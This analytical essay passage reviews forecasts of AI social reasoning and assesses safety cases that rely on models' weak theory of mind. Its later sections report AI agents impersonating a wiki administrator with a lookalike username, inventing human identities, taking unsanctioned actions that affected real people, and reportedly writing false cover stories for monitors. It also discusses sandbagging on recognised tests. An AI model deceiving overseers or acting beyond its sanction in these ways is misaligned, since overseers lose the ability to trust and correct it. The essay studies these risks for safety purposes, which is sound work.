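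Frey and Osborne's forecast about the models themselves has held up less well. They suspected that GPT-4 and its rivals were already close to the limit of what such models could do, because developers could hardly find many times more text than they had used, and larger training runs would be very expensive. But DeepSeek-R1, released less than two years after GPT-4, got full marks on a kind of false-belief story on which GPT-4 had scored lower than schoolchildren. However, Frey and Osborne were writing about scaling up existing models, and DeepSeek-R1 also had reasoning training.

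### McKinsey's dates

In 2017 the consulting firm McKinsey estimated when machines would match the top quarter of people at a range of abilities, including social and emotional reasoning, and in 2023 it brought those dates forward. Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote in a Deseret News opinion piece that the new dates for social and emotional reasoning were 20 to 25 years earlier than the old ones, and that McKinsey now expected AI to outdo three-quarters of workers at such skills by the mid-2030s. If both figures refer to the same milestone, the 2017 estimate was roughly 2055 to 2060.

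The size of this revision does not show that the new date is right. Checking either date properly would require giving the same test of social reasoning to a model and a broad sample of workers. The closest existing evidence comes from much narrower tests. In 2023, GPT-4 scored well above the average adult on the Strange Stories, but that does not show that it beat three-quarters of adults, and explaining short stories is a small part of what a nurse or a manager does. For written tests, though, the date forecast in 2017 looks decades too late, and the mid-2030s may be too late as well.

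The McKinsey Global Institute is much more cautious about actual work. In *Agents, robots, and us*, a later report on US jobs, it judges that social and emotional skills "mostly remain beyond AI's reach" and that AI agents would need to interpret intention and emotion before they could automate much more.

The report's breakdown of working hours shows how much this matters. The table covers only nonphysical work, so the limits of robots don't affect the comparison. The first two columns give shares of all US working hours in 2024, and the last is calculated from them.

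| Nonphysical work | Share of all hours | Share that existing technology could automate | Automatable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs social and emotional skills | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| Doesn't need them | 42% | 36% | 86% |

These figures are McKinsey's judgments of what the technology can do, not measurements. Theory of mind is roughly the ability to interpret intention and emotion, and models already do this well on many tests. So either the low figure reflects something the tests leave out, such as noticing unprompted that a colleague is upset, or McKinsey's assessment is out of date.

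The McKinsey Global Institute also expects negotiation and coaching to be among the skills that automation changes least by 2030. That forecast is unresolved, but it may already be proving wrong. Frey and Osborne noted in 2023 that Walmart was using AI to negotiate prices with some of its suppliers.

### Whether bigger models would be enough

Among researchers who tested the early models, Sap and colleagues doubted in 2022 that making models bigger would give them social intelligence, and Sclar and colleagues doubted in 2023 that scale alone would give them theory of mind. These predictions have no date or target score, so it is hard to say what would count against them.

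Sap and colleagues also expected large models in general to do about as badly as GPT-3. This was wrong from the start, because PaLM was already well ahead of GPT-3 on SocialIQa, and GPT-4 soon was too.

The doubt about scale itself is harder to assess because the leading developers have not enlarged their models while keeping everything else the same. GPT-4 had different training text from GPT-3 and went through more training afterward. More controlled comparisons give the doubt some support. Instruction tuning greatly improved PaLM's score on nested beliefs without making the model larger, and part of the OLMo 2 models' improvement with size came only from a stronger tendency to name the old location.

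Developers usually increase the amount of training text along with the size of the model, and the comparison of OLMo 2 with Pythia suggests that extra size helps only if there is enough text. Someone who counts text as part of scale could reasonably treat this as evidence that scale helps.

The pessimism about scores was wrong. The narrower claim that size alone would not be enough has not been disproved, mostly because nobody has relied on size alone. Developers also changed the training text, the tuning and later the reasoning, so the narrower claim would have been of little use to anyone planning ahead in 2022, even if it was true.

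### A bet on films and novels

One of the most checkable forecasts is a 2024 bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) sets out ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

Two of the tasks depend heavily on theory of mind:

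- **A new film.** The AI has to follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters' conflicts and motivations and how these changed.
- **A new novel.** The AI has to answer similar questions reliably, including about things that ordinary readers would understand but the text never states.

In both cases the AI can't read reviews first. Because the works are new, contamination is much less of a problem than with published test stories. A novel's characters also have motives that develop over hundreds of pages, which is much closer to ordinary life than the short story about a moved marble in the Sally-Anne test.

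A panel of judges will decide the result. They should count a task as feasible if an AI could do it for a modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage suggest could be a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. At those odds, he would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, so he was apparently very confident. But both men promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. This makes the odds weaker evidence of Brundage's beliefs than they would be in an ordinary bet. The odds also don't show how confident Marcus was, as the announcement points out.

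Other forecasters favored Marcus. On Metaculus, a site that pools people's predictions, the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed an 83% chance for Marcus and 17% for Brundage on January 6, 2025, based on 54 forecasters. That day, the site also showed a 99% chance that before 2030 AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.

These forecasts are compatible, because the bet also includes Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries. Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win, so he needs at least one of those three. The 17% therefore mostly reflects doubts about prize-winning work and has very little to do with social reasoning. It is also almost two years old, and models have improved a lot since.

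In a shorter-term prediction, Marcus said that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and that he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Jessica Taylor marked this as correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection that scores old forecasts, and added that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task.

The bet has another year to run. The best models of December 2026 are much stronger than the ones Taylor was judging, so the 99% forecast about novels will probably prove right, with years to spare. But "reliably" sets a high standard, and models that answer nearly every question about a short story still make mistakes when several events matter at once. Success with novels would not settle the film task, which adds hours of video and requires a sense of humor.

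### Surveys and ratings by experts

*When Machines Overtake Us* (Hans, 2017) reported some of the forecasts from a survey of AI experts published that year. They expected machines to outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high school essays by 2026 and driving trucks by 2027. None of these tasks measures social reasoning directly. The essay date seems to have been too late, since by 2023 Frey and Osborne were calling essays by GPT-4 and similar models astonishingly human-like. Models learned to write and to answer questions about beliefs largely from the same text, so forecasters who underestimated progress in writing could easily have underestimated progress on belief questions too.

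The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, rates what AI can already do rather than forecasting what it will do. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) presents nine scales, including one for social interaction, each with five levels. The levels that AI has yet to reach show which abilities the experts expect to be harder.

GPT-4o is at level 2 on the social interaction scale, the same level as Sony's social robot AIBO. The experts credited GPT-4o with a strong social memory but marked it down for having no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. Level 3 tasks include coordinating turn-taking at an intersection, and level 4 tasks include attracting a waiter's attention. A chatbot would struggle with these tasks however well it understood people, so the rating is a poor guide to its theory of mind.

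The OECD states that "AI lacks theory of mind, making it unable to infer social intentions". That was too strong even for November 2024, which is when the OECD says its ratings apply. It would have been fairer to say that AI uses theory of mind unreliably. In the *SimpleToM* stories, GPT-4o could nearly always say whether a character knew about a hidden problem, but it seldom took this into account when judging the character's behavior.

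The OECD's scales are also inconsistent with one another. The OECD places the best models at level 3 on its language scale, and its summary of that level includes "advanced logical and social reasoning ability". On its social interaction scale, describing a scene from another person's perspective, which is similar to answering a false-belief question, is a level 5 task and one of the hardest listed. The OECD acknowledges that many researchers may disagree with its ratings, and that different scales place the same weakness (models making things up) at different levels.

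The OECD's *From PISA to AI* says that the ratings cover systems released up to the end of 2024, so they predate o3 and GPT-5. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) uses the indicators to estimate how exposed occupations are to AI. If the rating for social interaction is out of date, jobs that depend on social skills may look less exposed than they are.

### Which way the errors ran

| Forecast | Made | Due | Standing in December 2026 |
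|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: work needing social intelligence stays with people | 2013 | About 2033 | Too slow for remote work |
| McKinsey: AI matches the top quarter of people at social and emotional reasoning | 2017 | About 2055–2060 | Too slow, at least for written tests |
| Sap and colleagues: other large models do about as badly as GPT-3 | 2022 | No date | Too slow |
| Sap and colleagues, Sclar and colleagues: scale alone is not enough | 2022–2023 | No date | Never cleanly tested |
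| Frey and Osborne: language models are near their limit | 2023 | No date | Too slow |
| Frey and Osborne: in-person work and long relationships stay with people | 2023 | No date | Open |
| Brundage: AI can do eight of the ten tasks | 2024 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Metaculus: AI can answer questions about a novel | By January 2025 | Before 2030 | Open, probably right |
| Marcus: no system solves more than four of the ten tasks | 2025 | End of 2025 | Right |

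Every clearly wrong forecast in the table was too slow, partly because the long-range forecasts can't yet be shown to be too fast. A prediction that an event will happen in 2055 can be proved too slow if the event happens earlier, but it can't be proved too fast until 2055 has passed.

Many forecasts with short deadlines have also been wrong in the other direction, by overestimating progress. Taylor scored 12 predictions about AI in 2025. Nine were too optimistic, and only one, Taylor's own, was too pessimistic. This sample is also skewed because, as Taylor points out, people who make striking predictions about the next year or two tend to be enthusiasts. None of the nine was specifically about social reasoning, so they don't show that anyone was too optimistic about it, but they do suggest that it's a mistake to assume forecasters always underestimate AI.

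None of the forecasts in the table includes all three of a theory-of-mind benchmark, a score and a date. An example would be a forecast that, by the end of 2025, a plainly prompted model would match the 87.5% that people scored on FANToM under the all-or-nothing rule. Without such forecasts, we can say that many people expected slower progress, but not how many months off they were on any particular test.

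Forecasts about practical use have held up better than expectations about test scores. Sap and colleagues' expectation about other models' scores proved wrong within a year, and McKinsey's 2017 date now looks decades late for written tests. But Marcus was right about 2025, and Frey and Osborne's claim about in-person work still stands. It makes sense that use would lag behind scores, because employers also have to trust a model and some jobs require a physical body. Claims about use are also harder to refute, however. Testing a new model can quickly disprove a prediction about a benchmark, while the claim about in-person work has no deadline or agreed measure, so it could be wrong for years before anyone could show it.

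## Safety arguments that rest on weak social reasoning

A model that can't work out what people believe should find it hard to deceive them for long. Low scores on theory-of-mind tests can therefore support an argument that a model is safe, but that argument weakens as scores rise. How long it holds depends at least as much on which test, threshold and model it uses as on the speed of progress.

### The argument in steps

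Engineers in dangerous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case can take the form of an inability argument, which is the argument that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks an ability that the harm requires.

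*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases for advanced models will rely on inability arguments, meaning arguments that a model lacks dangerous abilities. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) provides a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The first paper also predicts that such arguments won't last, because if models keep improving, they will eventually have those abilities. Developers will then have to argue instead that the abilities won't cause unacceptable harm.

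Applied to social reasoning, the argument has three steps:

1. Sustained deception or manipulation requires a certain level of theory of mind.
2. The model is below that level.
3. If the model were above it, tests would have shown this.

Slater and colleagues nearly state the first step. They call planning what others will believe "almost certainly necessary but not sufficient" for a model to pursue a harmful goal covertly. Their example is an agent that misbehaves and then frames another by making some evidence easy to find and suppressing the rest. They don't conclude that models are safe, and say their results can't settle how safe models are in real use.

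Anthropic makes a broader claim of the same type in its *Risk Report* (2026). The section on misalignment rests on eight claims, the first of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Theory of mind is probably part of this ability, because acting unnoticed requires some ability to predict what a monitor will see and conclude, as well as technical skill.

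### Whether the harm needs the skill

Some deception needs very little theory of mind. Moody (2026) describes on Techdirt how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Some of the agents posed as the site's administrator under a name that replaced the Latin "e" with a similar-looking Cyrillic letter. This trick works on anyone who reads quickly and is well known from online fraud, so a model could copy it without considering what any particular reader believes.

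Moody also reports that agents invented human identities to manipulate people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model, Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Such incidents are better evidence about this kind of harm than any score on stories about moved objects.

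In experiments by Moore and colleagues, o3 did no better than chance at persuading a program whose views it had to discover, yet it persuaded people better than human persuaders did. An inability argument based on the first result would have been wrong about o3's ability to persuade people.

The first step is more convincing for deception that has to fit what a particular person knows and hold up when that person checks it. A model hiding sabotage from an overseer would need to track which records she had read and what she had concluded from them. Even this may not require deeply nested beliefs. "She thinks I don't know about the test" is only second-order, and Slater and colleagues found that the newer models did about as well on second-order goals as on first-order ones. So the difficulty models still have with fourth-order questions may offer little protection.

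### Whether people are the right yardstick

Parity with people is a convenient threshold because many studies report a human score, but harm may become likely at a different level. The table extends the success rates at creating false beliefs from the study by Slater and colleagues to five attempts, assuming each attempt is independent.

| | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
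|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 90% | Under 1% |
| People | 55% | 98% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | Over 99% | 32% |

A fraudster who contacts many people may need only one success, which Claude Opus 4.1 would usually get even though it scored well below people. A model hiding something from a careful overseer may have to succeed every time. GPT-5 scored well above people but would usually fail at least once in five attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a person who catches one lie will look harder for the next, but the right threshold still depends on the harm.

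The human comparison group matters too. Slater and colleagues point out that people in real settings often have more expertise and motivation than online participants, and may have AI tools of their own. Parity with online participants would be too cautious a threshold for an overseer with complete logs and a second model to read them, because that overseer could catch a deceiver who would fool most of those participants.

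A low score is also evidence only about the model tested. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out less than two months apart, but their success rates at creating false beliefs differed by 32 points. A safety case for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have cited a score no better than people's, but that score would have offered no reassurance about GPT-5, which was already public.

### Whether the tests would have shown it

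A test can miss an ability that better prompting or added tools would bring out. Yi and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, with Discrete World Models (a 2024 method that has the model describe how events change the situation), and with their own program, PDDL-MIND. The table shows how far the model scored below people each time, in percentage points.

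| Set | Ordinary prompt | Discrete World Models | PDDL-MIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 13.1 | 15.9 | 8.4 ahead |
| MuMA-ToM | 34.9 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| FANToM, average | 51.2 | 29.8 | 12.4 |

On MuMA-ToM, the model trailed humans by 35 points with an ordinary prompt, but by 7 with a method published the year before the model's release. The same method slightly lowered the model's score on MMToM-QA and lowered GPT-4o's by 25 points, so testers need to try several methods and keep the best result.

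PDDL-MIND arguably supplies part of the ability being tested. That matters a lot for deciding whether the model has theory of mind, but much less for safety, because an agent that can write and run programs could build something similar. GPT-4o's score on MuMA-ToM nearly doubled even when it had to write its own rules. A safety case applies to a particular environment, so evidence about a model without tools doesn't cover the same model with them.

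A model might also hold back if it recognizes a test. Slater and colleagues saw no sign of this in their study, but they note that researchers have no established tools for investigating it. Anthropic says its misalignment assessment is limited partly because models may recognize tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than it believes.

An invented example shows how much these problems weaken the evidence from a low score. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability. Models without it always score low, and so do 30% of models with it, because of poor prompting or because they hold back. After a low score, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.50), or 23%. It would fall to about 5% if only 5% of able models scored low. A safety case that relies on a low score therefore also needs evidence about how thorough the testing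 was.

### How long the reassurance would have lasted

If scores rise in a straight line, the number of months until an inability argument expires is

(*θ* − *m* − *s*) / *r*

where *θ* is the score at which the harm becomes possible, *m* is a safety margin, *s* is the model's score now, and *r* is the number of points gained per month.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.6% on MuMA-ToM when tested in the ordinary way, and the measured rate of improvement on the test was 1.05 points a month. The table starts from the model's release in September 2025.

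| Threshold | Expires with no margin | Expires with a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 93.5% (parity with people) | June 2028, after 33 months | September 2027, after 24 months |
| 80% | May 2027, after 20 months | August 2026, after 11 months |
| 70% | August 2026, after 11 months | October 2025, after 1 month |

Depending on the threshold and margin, the argument either stopped holding over a year ago or will hold for another 18 months. The data can't show which row is right because no one has established a link between any of these scores and the ability to deceive an overseer.

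The rate of improvement is also uncertain. The published percentages fit a sample of 280 questions rather than the full 900, so the 16.8-point improvement has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. That margin alone means parity could come anywhere from about two to more than five years after September 2025.

The choice of test matters even more. The same calculation gives parity with humans in late 2027 on MMToM-QA and never on FANToM. A developer who wanted lasting reassurance could cite FANToM and a critic could cite MMToM-QA, both with correct arithmetic. But the FANToM forecast is implausible, because PDDL-MIND nearly doubled the same model's score on that test.

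Linear extrapolation would have badly underestimated progress on Kosinski's false-belief tasks. The best GPT-3 models solved 5% of them in January 2022 and 20% in November 2022, a gain of 1.5 points a month. At that rate, a model would have reached 75% in about December 2025. GPT-4 came out four months after the November model, and its June 2023 version scored 75%. A safety argument that relied on models scoring below 75% would have held for at most seven months after November 2022, instead of the three years the trend implied.

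Kosinski's all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates such jumps, so MuMA-ToM scores may well be more predictable. Still, nothing in the earlier scores indicated that the jump was coming. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem in its report, which lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

### Low risk because of limited capabilities

Anthropic's report is a recent example of how much a safety argument can depend on a model's inability to do something. The report was published on August 14, 2026, and covers the period up to July 15. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

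METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models had limited capabilities, not that safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

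Anthropic's case has eight claims, but METR's agreement rested mainly on a lack of capability. This argument concerns capabilities in general, not theory of mind specifically. It still has the same problem as an argument from weak social reasoning, because it stops holding when capabilities grow, and the evidence was already 97 days old when the review came out.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

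### Models the public can't test

Outside researchers mostly test publicly available models, but developers have stronger ones. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was heavily using a model internally that it had no plans to release. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the stronger models could be released safely.

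This shortens any warning from public scores. Of the 33 months to parity on MuMA-ToM, 15 have passed, leaving 18 for public models. Mills doesn't say how many months ahead the internal models are. If they were six months ahead, they would reach parity in 12 months, and outsiders might not find out until later.

Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to come from its own use of its models than from outside use. A safety argument based on inability therefore has to cover the strongest model the company uses, even if that model is never released to the public.

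Mills also reports that, according to researchers, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for human monitors. If that is accurate, it counts against the claim that models are too weak at social reasoning to deceive people, because a good cover story has to anticipate what a monitor will accept. A less worrying explanation is that training that penalizes suspicious-looking reasoning may produce innocent-looking text without the model representing any monitor's beliefs. Mills cites anonymous sources and gives no test results, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

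### What the weakness is still worth

The one real strength of inability arguments is that serious harm usually takes several skills at once. If a kind of deception requires tracking beliefs, planning over many steps and avoiding technical monitoring, the argument holds until the model has all three skills. Slater and colleagues suspect that current models still can't pursue long tasks coherently enough to do significant harm, although this ability is improving.

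There are usually several ways to cause a given harm, so a safety argument that rests on a model's weak social reasoning fails as soon as the model becomes capable of any one of them. For example, a model that can't maintain a complicated lie may still be able to deceive people by registering a lookalike username.

Some remaining weaknesses are relevant to serious deception. Models still find the certified fourth-order questions in HOPTOM hard, even with reasoning switched on. A lie told to several people who learn different things at different times could make similar demands, since the model would have to remember who knew what about whom. Models are also better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which is somewhat reassuring. But the difference is much smaller for GPT-5, and Slater and colleagues single this out as a reason for concern about the most capable model.

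Weak social reasoning is also a hazard in itself. In the *SimpleToM* story about the snake in the toolbox, GPT-4o overlooked that the neighbor didn't know about the danger. An assistant that made this mistake in real use might fail to warn someone in danger. It could also make other ordinary mistakes, such as sending a confidential message to someone who shouldn't see it. Many of the people harmed by such mistakes would never have been targets of deception.

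Slater and colleagues expect many useful agents to need the skill they tested, such as an assistant that makes sure a user realizes a friend's flight will probably be late. This takes much the same planning as making someone believe something false, so a developer can't easily improve one ability without the other. Customers want assistants that understand them, so developers have a strong commercial reason to remove the weakness that the safety argument relies on.

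### A version that can expire and be renewed

An inability argument could still be useful if it came with an expiry date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until a system is retired, so regular renewal would fit established practice. A renewable argument about social reasoning would need a stated threshold, a margin, a retest date and a trigger.

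Developers should define the threshold by naming a harm, a test and a score, and explain why a model below that score couldn't cause the harm. The threshold should apply to the best result testers can get with any available prompt or tool, preferably on new questions. Developers should also record any later changes to it. Anthropic, for example, updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its last two risk reports. Such changes may be justified, but readers need to be able to tell when a model is below the threshold only because the threshold changed.

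The margin has to cover measurement error and abilities that the tests missed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MuMA-ToM, sampling error is about 6 points. A tester who used only an ordinary prompt would need another 28 points to allow for the ability that Discrete World Models brought out. Together these take up 34 of the 35 points between the model and people. So a gap that seemed large enough to give 33 months of reassurance would have given almost none on the day the model came out. Better testing is the obvious remedy, since a tester who had already tried the stronger methods would need a smaller margin.

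The retest date depends on how fast scores might rise. A 10-point margin would last more than nine months at the rate measured on MuMA-ToM, but less than six weeks at the rate on Kosinski's tasks between November 2022 and June 2023, which was nearly 8 points a month. A fixed calendar is therefore risky. It would be safer to retest every substantially stronger model before anyone uses it internally, and existing models when they get new tools or a better prompting method appears.

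The trigger is the result that would invalidate the safety argument, plus the action the developer must then take. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) points out that companies' safety policies are meant to be forward-looking and safety cases are not, so the policy is the natural place for this commitment. Uncertainty should count against the developer. According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. A rule that required proof of those capabilities before a delay would have let the release go ahead on schedule.

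Someone outside the company should help judge whether a result has set off the trigger, because a developer could otherwise treat an ambiguous result as a pass. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

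The hardest part is making the response binding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the latest version of the company's safety policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helps when thresholds turn out to be badly chosen, but a developer that can waive the response under commercial pressure has committed only to reconsidering its plans.

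Once a model reaches the trigger, the inability argument no longer holds and the developer needs another, such as that monitoring and restrictions would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to deceive people. Those safeguards take time to build and test, so the work has to start well before then. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version of the company's risk report.
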